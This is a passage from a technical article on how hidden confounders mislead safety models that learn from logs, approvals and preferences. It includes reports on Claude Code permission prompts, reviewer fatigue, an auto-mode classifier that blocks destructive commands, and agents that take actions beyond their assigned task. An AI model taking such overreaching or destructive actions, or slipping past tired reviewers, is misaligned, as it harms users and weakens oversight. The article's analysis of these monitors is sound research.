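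The argument requires the environments' characteristics to vary independently. If companies with sturdier software also had a policy of restarting freely, the pattern would appear even if no engineer knew anything about individual services. If every company had the same share of fragile services and the same habits, there would be no variation to learn from.

In simulations with 500 environments and no confounding, Karlsson and Krijthe's test kept to its intended false alarm rate of 5%. A simpler test, which checks only whether the same action has different outcomes in different environments, raised more false alarms as outcomes began to vary between environments for reasons other than confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe's test detected confounding more often when the confounding was stronger and when there were more environments. In experiments based on records of twin births in different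 US states, detection got worse as they adjusted for more of the recorded confounders.

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) describes a later method that avoids some of that loss. The method fits one model of the operators' choices and one of the outcomes in each environment, then tests whether the two sets of fitted parameters are related. A positive result shows that at least one of the method's assumptions is false, but not which one. The cause could be a hidden confounder, a badly specified model or a real link between how teams work and how their services behave.

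The 2022 paper is the most optimistic about what a pass shows. It argues that dependence between the environments' characteristics can cause false alarms but not missed confounders, so a pass means there is no hidden confounder. This follows if the paper's remaining assumptions hold and the test has enough data to detect any confounding present. A safety team with logs from six companies could not rely on having enough data.

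### Instruments that agree or disagree

A team with several instruments can estimate the action's effect with each one and compare the results, which economists call an overidentification test. If all the instruments are valid and the action has the same effect on every service, the estimates should agree apart from sampling error.

The effect of a restart differs between services, so two valid instruments can disagree and fail the test. The two duty rotas discussed earlier were both valid, but they gave estimates of 13 and −4 percentage points because they changed decisions about different services. Agreement can also be misleading, since two rotas like the second would both give −4 and miss the danger to fragile services. Instruments with a shared flaw can agree too, for example if a manager steers delicate services to the more cautious lead on both rotas.

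A more direct check for confounding is to compare the estimate from a single instrument with the estimate from the plain log, because the two should match if nothing is hidden. In the first rota's log, the instrument gives 13 points and the plain log gives −4.6. In the second, they nearly match, at −4 and −4.6, even though the true effect is 13 and both are wrong by about 17 points.

### Checking the log against a small trial

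A randomised trial avoids many of these difficulties because it measures the true effect directly. Liu and Xie's test repeatedly resamples the log and the trial data, calculates the effect in each, and flags confounding if zero falls outside the middle 95% of the differences between the two effects.

In the 200-alert trial of restarts from the last section, the expected effect is 13 points, while the estimate from the log is −4.6 points. The gap of 17.6 points has a standard error of about 5, so the test would nearly always detect it. With 40 alerts, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the log would pass more often than not. Liu and Xie treat a pass as a sign that the log is probably unconfounded and that analysts can combine it with the trial. With only 40 alerts, that conclusion would be dangerous because the larger, misleading log would dominate the combined estimate.

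With a large enough sample, a yes-or-no test will reject a log even if its confounding is too weak to matter. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, therefore test whether confounding exceeds a chosen strength Λ, the same limit used in the bounds on risk. For each Λ, they calculate the range of effects consistent with the log. If the trial's effect lies outside that range, the confounding must be stronger than Λ.

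In the restart log, the range first reaches 13 points when Λ is about 6.5, so even an unlimited trial could show only that Λ is at least 6.5, although its true value is 9. With 200 alerts and an allowance of two standard errors, the lower limit falls to about 2.7. That would still stop a team from approving restarts on the assumption that Λ is 2. But a team needs an upper limit on Λ before it can trust the bounds, and the trial can't justify one.

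The comparison also assumes that the effect is the same in the trial and the log for cases with the same recorded facts. A cautious trial can easily break this assumption by screening out the cases that could expose the confounding, which here are the fragile services. In the earlier trial that left out 90% of them, the effect is −0.9 points, and a trial of 200 alerts would usually be too small to distinguish this from the log's −4.6.

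### Logs from deliberately different policies

Several logs are more useful if the policies that produced them differ widely. A single log can't give narrow assumption-free ranges for both actions, because the operators can't choose each action more than half the time. Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (2024), narrow the ranges by keeping only the values that fall within every log's range.

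Suppose one policy restarts all robust services and 90% of fragile ones, while another restarts 10% of robust services and no fragile ones. Each handles 1,000 alerts with the usual mix. The first policy's log has 185 failed restarts and 50 services left alone, so the true restart risk must be between 18.5% and 23.5%, depending on how many of those 50 would have failed if restarted. The second policy's log has 72.5 failures among services left alone and 50 restarts, so the risk of leaving a service alone must be between 7.25% and 12.25%. Restarting is therefore at least 6.25 percentage points riskier than leaving a service alone, whatever information the policies used. The original log's 4.9% failure rate for restarts is far below the 18.5% minimum, which shows that the log is confounded.

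Azizi and colleagues prove that for a single decision with two actions and two equally common hidden types, suitable pairs of policies can make the ranges as narrow as desired. All the policies must face the same mix of cases. They must also favour different actions, so at least one will often choose badly. In this example, the policy that restarts nearly everything causes 190 failures per 1,000 alerts, compared with the engineers' 72.

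A reinforcement learner was given the ranges as a head start in three simulated tasks, with 50,000 logged steps from each policy. Two logs from contrasting policies helped more than two from similar, nearly optimal ones. In a task where a hidden switch reversed the effect of moving left or right, the learner found the best policy from the contrasting logs alone, before any exploration. However, the hidden facts at each step did not depend on earlier steps, and the proof that the ranges are narrow doesn't extend to sequences.

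A related proposal is to randomize some of the operators' own choices. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, replaces an expert's action with a random one in a fraction σ of steps. In three simulated tasks where agents had to coordinate, larger values of σ produced more accurate causal graphs and reduced prediction errors under an unfamiliar, adversarial policy by up to a factor of 100. A model without a graph did equally well on the same data, so the graph itself contributed little. Randomness didn't prepare the models for a changed layout, where the error was 1.9 times that on the original layout at σ = 0.01 and 5.3 times at σ = 0.99.

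In Ghosh's setting, the hidden facts are the agents' intentions, which affect what happens next only through their recorded actions. Fragility affects the outcome directly, so random decisions would help much less if the log didn't mark them as random. If a coin flip replaced the engineers' decision in 10% of alerts, the logged restart risk would rise only from 4.9% to 6.5%, and at 50% it would still be only 12.7%. The team should record which decisions were random. It could then compare the random restarts, which fail 20.5% of the time, with the chosen ones, which fail 4.9% of the time. The difference reveals the confounding, and the random restarts give the correct risk. Ghosh advises against uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

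### Why a pass is weaker evidence than an alarm

All of these tests rely on information beyond the single log of situations, actions and outcomes. Hidden confounding can't be detected from that log alone, because operators choosing at random in each situation could have produced the same log. The extra information may be that restarts don't affect past outages, that a rota was random or that a trial covered the same services. If that information is correct, an alarm shows that the logged risk is unreliable. A pass supports the logged risk only if the test could also have detected any confounding large enough to change the decision.

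A team can specify in advance how large an error the test must rule out. The logged restart risk is 4.9% and the safety limit is 10%, so passing the test is useful only if it rules out an error of 5.1 percentage points. If 10 of 200 randomly assigned restarts failed, the 95% upper limit on the risk would be about 9%, which is below the safety limit. But the team would then have measured the restart risk well enough to decide without the log.

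## Do approvals, preferences and avoided actions show what is safe?

Many safety models learn from the actions people avoided, the requests they approved and the answers they preferred, without any data on outcomes. These decisions are useful because people often know about dangers that no log records, and nobody has to cause a failure to collect this data. But people also decide for reasons other than danger, such as time pressure or convenience, and the log rarely records those reasons either.

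### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes an expert's recorded behaviour and a known reward, and infers the prohibitions that best explain the behaviour. If the expert keeps passing up an action that would earn more reward, the method infers that the action is forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced the version that most later work builds on.

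The method assumes that the expert obeys the constraints and, among the permitted sequences of actions, favours those with higher rewards. For a sequence τ with reward r(τ) and a candidate set of constraints C,

P(τ | C) = exp(β × r(τ)) × 1(τ obeys C) / Z(C)

β measures how reliably the expert picks the best sequence, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β × r) over every sequence that obeys C, so that the probabilities add up to one. The likelihood of the whole log is the product of the probabilities of the sequences in it.

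Suppose engineers can respond to an alert by restarting the service, moving it to another machine or waiting, and the known rewards give these actions exp(β × r) values of 6, 3 and 1. Without constraints, Z is the sum of these values, 10, and the probability of a restart is 60%. But in 20 logged cases, the engineers moved the service 15 times, waited 5 times and never restarted it. A ban on restarts lowers Z to 4, which makes each logged choice 2.5 times as likely and the whole log 2.5²⁰, or about 91 million, times as likely. A ban on moving the service would give the log a probability of zero, because the log includes moves.

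Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the likelihood of the expert's demonstrations. Banning anything the expert never did raises that likelihood at least a little, so the algorithm also has to limit how many constraints it adds.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of constraints with a neural network ζ(s, a), which gives each action in each state a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The training alternates between two steps:

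1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Compare the policy's behaviour with the expert's, and change the network in the direction

(average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's sequences) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's sequences)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The update raises the score of actions that the expert takes more often than the policy does, and lowers the score of actions that the policy takes more often. A separate term pulls all scores towards 1 to discourage needless bans.

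*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process on a grid. The policy first takes the direct route to the goal, while the expert took a detour. The learner marks the part of the direct route that the expert never visited as forbidden, and the policy finds a new shortest path. These steps repeat until the policy's path matches the expert's.

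### When avoidance reveals a hidden danger

Anwar and colleagues give an example of this reasoning. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the lower one is quicker. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the simulator where the agent trains has no lion. An agent that only maximises its reward would take the lower bridge and be eaten, but one that has watched the expert take the longer route can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without learning why.

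The inference works because the lion is always at the same bridge and the agent can recognise that bridge. The restart log could support the same reasoning if it recorded the services' names and fragile services stayed fragile, because a team could then infer what the engineers knew about each service from their pattern of choices. Suppose every service had five alerts. The engineers restart robust services 90% of the time and fragile ones 10% of the time, so the team could label a service fragile if the engineers restarted it at most twice. This rule would misclassify fewer than 1% of services.

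The team couldn't tell from the pattern alone whether the engineers avoided those restarts because of the danger. It would also need some data on outcomes, such as the 40% failure rate among the few fragile services the engineers did restart.

### False permissions and false bans

Now suppose the lion is on the lower bridge only every other day, and the expert checks for it before choosing a bridge. The demonstrations include safe crossings of the lower bridge, so a ban on it would contradict the log. The learner therefore permits the bridge, and an agent that can't see the lion crosses it every day because it is quicker, even when the lion is there.

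The restart log leads to the same false permission. If every alert has the same recorded state and the log contains 500 restarts, the log has zero likelihood under a strict ban on restarts. The learner therefore allows restarts for every service, although their true risk is 20.5%. This would happen even if the engineers made no mistakes, because they would still restart the robust services.

A network with scores between 0 and 1 could give restarts an intermediate score, but that score would depend on the assumed reward. Suppose the reward makes a restart nine times as attractive as waiting, so the model expects restarts 90% of the time. The engineers restart only half the services, which a score of 1/9 for restarts would explain. If the reward makes a restart only 1.5 times as attractive, the score is 2/3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of rewards and constraints can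 explain the same demonstrations, which is why researchers usually assume that the reward is known. Even with the right reward, robust and fragile services would get the same score, because the network can't distinguish them.

A false ban occurs when the expert's hidden reason for avoiding an action has expired or had nothing to do with danger. Engineers might never restart a service while the log was being collected because an unrecorded data migration was running. The inferred ban would outlast the migration. If the service is robust, an agent that obeys the ban accepts a 5% risk of failure instead of 1%. Engineers might also leave a struggling service running to collect diagnostic data.

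Liu and colleagues treat constraints that change with circumstances as an open problem. The safe distance between merging cars depends on their speed, the traffic and the weather, so a fixed minimum distance learned from mixed conditions may be unsafe in bad weather and larger than necessary in slow traffic.

An agent could copy the expert directly instead of learning the constraint, but this also requires knowing what the expert knew. In the driving example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), the human driver hears car horns, but the recorded data is only visual. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for single decisions that uses a causal graph to determine whether imitation is feasible when the expert and the learner observe different things. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable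 and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert sees from noise that neither sees, and uses earlier parts of each history as instrumental variables.

The record doesn't show which services are fragile, so an agent could copy at most the engineers' overall restart rate. Restarting a random half of the services would cause 140 failures in 1,000 cases, almost twice the engineers' 72.

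### How confident can the learner be?

A demonstration log may be too small to establish a constraint, so some methods attach a confidence level to the constraint they infer. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that takes a confidence level from the user, such as 90%, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each sequence of actions, the algorithm estimates a distribution over how acceptable the sequence is, and uses a value near the bottom of that distribution instead of the average. With few demonstrations, the distribution is wide and the constraint is strict, but the algorithm can relax the constraint as more demonstrations are added.

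In tests on five simulated robots at 70% confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30% for all but one, a pendulum whose task was hard for every method. On another task, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced violations but also the reward.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to guardrails that allow or refuse an AI agent's actions. Users occasionally report the guardrail's mistakes, and the system turns these reports into general rules in plain language. It uses a general rule only if a cautious estimate of its reliability passes a threshold. The estimate is a low quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c, where s counts the cases that supported the rule and c the cases that contradicted it. With the 10% quantile, a rule with no contradicting cases scores 0.32 if it has one supporting case, 0.79 if it has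 nine, and 0.98 if it has 99.

Both methods measure the uncertainty that comes from having little data, but not the error that comes from a hidden confounder. If every logged restart produced a report, the rule "restarts are safe at high memory" would have about 475 supporting cases and 25 contradictions. It would score 0.94, although only 79.5% of services would survive a restart. A longer log would raise the score slightly but wouldn't remove the error.

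*LiSA* has a partial remedy. When similar cases have received opposite labels, it writes narrower rules for each side. For example, sharing information with a coworker may be fine for routine coordination but wrong when it includes a client's insurance details. This works only if the text of the case contains the fact that separates the two sides, so it can't help if nobody wrote down which services are fragile. Kim and colleagues also found that the system still worked well when 20% of the reported labels were flipped, but engineers who refuse restarts for a consistent private reason don't produce errors of that kind.

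### Learning without unsafe data

Some earlier methods inferred constraints from safe demonstrations alone, but they usually had to be given the equations that describe how actions change the state. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can do without the equations, but it usually lets an agent explore, or uses logs from policies that might have broken the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, published in October 2026, need neither the equations nor unsafe data. Their method, CF-KKT, creates the unsafe examples inside a model:

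1. It learns from the demonstrations how the expert's actions change the state.
2. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration, alters the actions at random and predicts what would have happened.
3. It adds up the predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come after the stretch ends.
4. If the total is higher than the expert's, it labels the altered stretch as unsafe and trains the constraint network on it.

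A second part of the training keeps the expert's actions within the constraint and checks that they look like the best choices the constraint allows.

Step 4 can be proved by contradiction, assuming that the expert's path is the best of all the safe paths. If an altered stretch earned more than the expert did and was also safe, following it and then continuing safely in the best possible way would give a safe path that beats the expert's. That contradicts the assumption, so the altered stretch must break the constraint somewhere.

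In four simulated mazes, the unsafe region that CF-KKT learned overlapped the true one with an average score of 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the leading earlier method for fixed logs, scored 0.425. On five robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, which also had access to 200,000 steps from policies that might have been unsafe. This is an advance for teams that can't risk collecting examples of unsafe behavior.

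The proof, though, assumes an optimal expert, a known reward and a constraint that depends only on the recorded state, which leaves the constraint as the only explanation for the expert's restraint. In the tests, the constraints depended on recorded quantities such as position. An engineer who leaves a service alone because another incident is more urgent would violate these assumptions, and the method would treat the missed restart as evidence of danger. Zhang and colleagues describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions that they don't expect to hold exactly in practice.

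A hidden fact also gives the method contradictory labels for the same recorded state. In the restart log, the 500 actual restarts are safe examples. In the other 500 cases, the engineers waited although a restart looked more rewarding, so the method would label a restart unsafe. In a simplified version of the training, one squared penalty applies when the constraint value of a restart rises above zero (the unsafe side) and another when it falls below a positive margin. The value that minimizes the total penalty is always above zero, so the method would ban all restarts. In this example, a ban is safer than a blanket permission, with a risk of 7.5% instead of 20.5%. But the method used no data on failures, and it would have reached the same ban if restarts were harmless and the engineers had been busy half the time.

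### What an approval records

Approvals seem to be more direct evidence of safety than avoided actions, because someone answered a question about a specific command. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't show how carefully people answer, since careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless.

Anthropic measured attention separately, in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, but testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have clicked through them faster from the start.

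On these figures, a safety model can learn very little from one approval. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as in the study, and 97% of the safe ones. An approval then lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 0.1% to 0.089%. A refusal raises it to about 0.45%, so more than 99% of refused commands are still safe. Keeping only approvals from early in a session would help little, because even then people approved 83% of the dangerous commands.

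A model can predict such decisions very well without learning what is dangerous. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users would let an agent access their data. Its predictions matched users' choices 94.4% of the time when it was confident, and 66.9% of the time overall for users with no history. On Claude Code's permission prompts, a program that always predicted approval would match 97% of decisions and approve every dangerous command.

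The prompts are also a selected sample of what agents do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A log of approvals therefore contains fewer decisions from the people who trust the agent most, and few or none about the commands they allow automatically.

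In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the reasons for their decisions. These decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Trust, time pressure and the importance of the task affected how closely they reviewed the action. A log of commands and answers omits many of these facts. For example, a developer may approve deleting a folder because the agent is working in a disposable copy of the project. If the log doesn't record that, a classifier may learn to allow the same deletion on a live system.

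Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. They also recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, an engineer might refuse a restart because users haven't been moved yet, then approve it ten minutes later once they have. If the log records only "no", the safety model could learn a permanent ban. Recording "not until the users have moved" would supply the missing condition.

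Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may reject a safe plan just because it isn't what they wanted.

### The production comparison

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved commands themselves with sessions in auto mode. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each command and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual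 approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database.

The ratio of the two rates is 2.6, which gives an E-value of about 4.7. A hidden fact that was associated with manual approval and with serious harm by a factor of about 4.7 each could explain the whole gap. If both factors were 3, the hidden fact would reduce the ratio only to about 1.5.

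The mix of tasks could meet that requirement, even though it sounds demanding. Users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for delicate work. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Suppose 9% of flagged sessions that touch a production system involve serious harm, compared with 1% of other flagged sessions, and that the review mode has no effect on either rate. The reported rates would still follow if 66% of the manual sessions and 17.5% of the auto sessions touched production. These shares are invented, but a large difference in harm between production sessions and other sessions is plausible, because a session that never comes near a production system has far fewer chances to cause harm as serious as deleting a production database.

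The comparison could instead underestimate the harm the classifier prevented, because people who turned on auto mode may have given the agent longer and more ambitious tasks. Recording the type of task, the systems the agent could reach and the length of the session would allow a fairer comparison.

An E-value doesn't account for selection bias, and both percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 126 sessions in each mode involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all of those along with 1,874 harmless manual sessions and 5,124 harmless auto sessions, the rates among flagged sessions would be exactly 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto. This could happen if longer sessions were more likely to trigger a flag and auto sessions ran longer. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report the total number of sessions in each mode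 and grade a random sample of the unflagged ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so readers can't calculate the sampling error either.

The controlled study avoids most of these problems because the classifier and the testers judged the same 1,053 commands, all of which the researchers knew were dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Neither self-selection nor the mix of tasks can explain this difference.

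The study is strong evidence that the classifier catches more commands of this kind than an ordinary reviewer, but it doesn't measure how much harm the classifier prevents in real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, which could have made them careless, but knowing that they were being evaluated, though not on what, could have made them more careful. A catch rate is also hard to interpret without the share of safe commands blocked, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

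The size of the production gap is less reliable than its direction. In the study, people missed dangerous commands 7.8 times as often as the classifier did, compared with the ratio of 2.6 in production. Real users may be more careful than paid testers, or some harm may come from actions that neither kind of review would stop. Task mix and flagging could explain the rest of the difference, or make the difference look smaller than it is.

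### Rules that decide what people see

Approval rates are harder to compare when the permission system determines which actions a person is asked to approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

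The study compared three designs. In the first, people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all 7 that overreached, to the person. In the third, people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money, and then saw only actions in the categories they had marked "ask".

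| Design | Overreaching actions | Shown to a person | Approved when shown | Went ahead in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 238 | 238 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model reviews first | 308 | 308 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 245 | 199 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The approval rates with and without rules describe different sets of decisions, so comparing them doesn't show that writing rules makes people more willing to approve overreach when they see it. In the design with rules, 31 overreaching actions never reached a person because of a "never" rule, and 15 ran automatically under "allow". The people who most objected to an action had often already blocked it with a rule, so its approval rate doesn't include them.

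The effect is clearest for reading private messages. Of the 35 people who set rules, 10 chose "never" for private information, 2 chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". When the request came up, 17 of those 23 approved it, or 74%. If the other 12 had answered in line with their rules, the approval rate for the whole group would have been 54%. An approval classifier trained only on answers to the prompts would learn the 74% rate. The log should therefore count a standing rule as a decision, even though it produces no prompt.

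This kind of selection explains only part of the gap. If the same assumption held for all 7 actions, the approval rate in the design with rules would be 60.4%, the total share of actions that went ahead. That is still 20 percentage points above the rate for people who were asked to approve every action.

The total is the better figure for comparing the designs because it includes every overreaching action. But Yan recruited some participants later and assigned all of them to the design with rules, so the full sample isn't purely randomised. Among the 94 people from the initial randomised recruitment, that design blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval, with a 95% interval from 9.8 to 40.2. Only 16 of the 94 had set rules. The designs also differed in several ways, including when people made their decisions and how many prompts they saw. The experiment can therefore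 show that the design with rules, as a whole, protected people less, but not which part of it was responsible.

An approved action that goes beyond the task isn't necessarily harmful. The agent called the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, and in each design at least 84% of the people shown this action approved it. Yan distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted the agent to take such actions. Neither establishes whether the action would have hurt anyone, which the simulation couldn't test because it had no real consequences.

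### Preferences from people who wrote the prompts

Developers also train language models on preferences. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one people will choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the person who judges the answers often also wrote the prompt. That person's knowledge and goals are confounders because they affect both the prompt and the choice of answer. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer such answers. A reward model trained without information about who judged the answers may predict that everyone with a niche question wants jargon.

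The same thing could happen with advice about restarts. Suppose experienced engineers choose a bare restart command nine times out of ten over a longer answer that first tells them to check for unsaved work, while newcomers choose the longer answer nine times out of ten. If experienced engineers write 90% of the questions about restarts, the bare command wins 82% of the logged comparisons. If the developer had instead assigned these questions at random to equal numbers of both groups, the bare command would have won 50%. A reward model trained on the log would score the bare command higher for newcomers too, who are most likely to need the warning.

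Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three conditions under which logged preferences match the preferences people would have if a developer assigned the prompts and answers. The recorded choice must be the person's real choice for that pair of answers. No hidden fact may influence both which texts people see and how they judge them. Every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing. If the conditions hold only among people of the same type, the developer must record the type, and each type must have some chance of judging every combination.

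Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when that last requirement fails, using a public dataset in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Those judging harmlessness mostly wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, while those judging helpfulness asked for assistance. An augmented version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests. This let them vary how closely the type of prompt followed the judge's goal.

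When the two matched perfectly, as in the original data, three kinds of reward model did well on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on the missing combinations was just under 55%, barely above chance. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mixed cases. A model trained to ignore signs of the prompt's type did better than a plain one, especially when most of the data still matched.

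The models in this test knew each judge's goal, so they failed because combinations were missing from the data, not because the goal was hidden. Ordinary preference logs usually don't record the goal, so they would have confounding as well as the same gap in coverage. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their goals from other information about them. They prefer to change how developers collect the data, and consider randomly assigned prompts the gold standard. For the restart advice, random assignment would give newcomers' and experienced engineers' preferences their proper weight, but the developer would still have to measure failures to find out which answer is safer.

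## What offline reinforcement learning tests with hidden variables show

Several groups have built learning methods for logs with hidden confounders and compared them with ordinary methods, mostly in simulated games, robots and hospitals. The new methods usually score higher, and in some tests the ordinary ones barely work. It is much less clear that confounding causes the gap. Hiding a variable also takes information away from the learner, and some of the ordinary methods might have failed on a complete log too.

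### Hiding a variable on purpose

A typical test starts with a simulator where researchers can observe every variable. They have a capable policy choose actions using all the variables, and they log what happens. Then they delete one variable from the log and from what the learner observes. If that variable influenced both the policy's actions and the outcomes, it is a hidden confounder. The researchers can still run the learned policy in the simulator to measure its actual performance.

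Zhu and colleagues found so few benchmarks with hidden variables that they made four of their own from a pendulum-balancing task. Their correction for confounding reweights the logged steps using a recorded variable that lies between action and outcome, as in front-door adjustment. They report that existing offline learners did better with this correction.

Deleting a variable does two kinds of damage, which the restart example lets us measure separately:

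| Log used for training | Agent sees fragility | What the agent learns to do | Failures in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' choices | Yes | Restart robust services only | 55 |
| Coin flips | No | Leave every service alone | 75 |
| Engineers' choices | No | Restart every service | 205 |

An agent that can't see fragility has to treat all services alike, which causes 20 more failures even when it learns the correct risks. Confounding adds another 130. Researchers who compared only the 55 failures with the 205 would attribute all 150 extra failures to confounding. To separate the two effects, they need a control in which the learner lacks the variable but the data are unconfounded, either because the logging policy ignored the variable or because the learner gathered its own data.

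### Worlds that fit the same log

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, start from the fact that many different worlds can produce the same log. They train a set of models, each with its own account of the hidden factor, of how operators responded to it and of what the actions lead to. The models differ in the size of the hidden factor, in their starting assumptions and in their architecture, but all of them have to fit the logged histories. Each model then gives its own estimate of an action's value under the new policy. The variance of these estimates across models is the delphic uncertainty, and it forms one part of the total:

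total variance = chance in the outcomes + error from limited data + disagreement between worlds

More data shrinks the error from limited data but leaves the disagreement between worlds in place. The learner therefore subtracts a penalty from its ordinary estimate:

penalised value = ordinary value − λ × variance across worlds

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pace and colleagues add it to conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method that already lowers the value of actions outside the log.

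For the restart log, suppose the set contains two worlds, the one with fragile services and the one where operators flipped coins. The risk from restarting is 20.5% in the first and 4.9% in the second, a variance of 0.0061. The risk from leaving the service alone is 7.5% in the first and 9.5% in the second, a variance of 0.0001. Any λ above about 7.7 makes the agent leave services alone, which is the right choice. Ordinary pessimism could not do this, because both actions are equally common in the log.

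But the result depends on which worlds are in the set. The assumption-free range is 50 points wide for both actions. If the worlds were spread evenly over those ranges, both actions would get the same penalty and the restart would still look better. A handful of neural networks may not include the true world, and they may not disagree most where the log is most misleading. Pace and colleagues say only that a subset of the possible worlds was enough to improve results in practice.

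Their simulated test concerns patients with sepsis. The logging policy had access to each patient's diabetes status, but the log did not record it. They measured confounding by Γ, the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same action under different values of the hidden fact. For the restart log, that ratio is 90% to 10%, or 9. As they raised Γ from 1 towards 100, ordinary offline learners got worse and the penalised learner's advantage over them grew. Delphic uncertainty rose with Γ and was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects depended on diabetes.

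This test has better controls than most. Two more learners trained directly in the simulator, one seeing diabetes status and one not, so the gap between them measures the performance lost by not seeing it. At Γ = 1 the logging policy ignored diabetes, so if an offline learner does worse there than the simulator-trained learner that couldn't see diabetes status, the difference is ordinary offline error. The extra loss at higher Γ comes from the logging policy's use of the hidden diabetes status. Some of that loss could still be a coverage problem, since a policy that relies heavily on diabetes status leaves few examples of the treatments it avoids in each group.

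Delphic uncertainty can track confounding here because a simulated patient's diabetes lasts for the whole history and shows up in the recorded data, whereas a log of single restarts has no such evidence of a hidden variable.

### Hospital records with columns removed

Pace and colleagues also used real records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, with rewards for avoiding circulatory failure. They removed up to 14 variables, such as age, weight and diagnoses, before training, then restored them to estimate how well each learned policy would do.

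With no variables removed, conservative Q-learning scored 68.2 and the penalised version 67.6, a difference within the error. With all 14 variables removed, the scores were 59.3 and 62.2, while copying the doctors scored 59.6. The penalty recovered about a third of the 8.9 points that conservative Q-learning lost. With one variable removed at a time, the penalised learner had the highest average for 12 of the 14. It gained most where doctors had relied heavily on the variable. Without the neurological diagnosis, for example, it scored 65.7, against 61.8 for copying and 59.6 for conservative Q-learning.

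These gains are modest and believable, and the method does little harm when no variables are hidden. This test doesn't control for lost information, so some of the six points still missing may be impossible to recover for any learner without access to the 14 variables.

The larger difficulty is that the scores are themselves estimates from the log, because nobody treated a patient with these policies. The scores correct for the 14 variables that the researchers removed, but not for facts the hospital never recorded, such as the medical history and social circumstances that Pace and colleagues say matter to doctors' decisions. If those missing facts bias the scores, the bias may favour policies that stay close to what the doctors did, and the penalised policy was closer to the doctors' choices than the other offline learners were. Six clinicians who compared treatment choices without knowing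 their source also supported the method, but they were judging simulated patients.

### The causal Bellman equation

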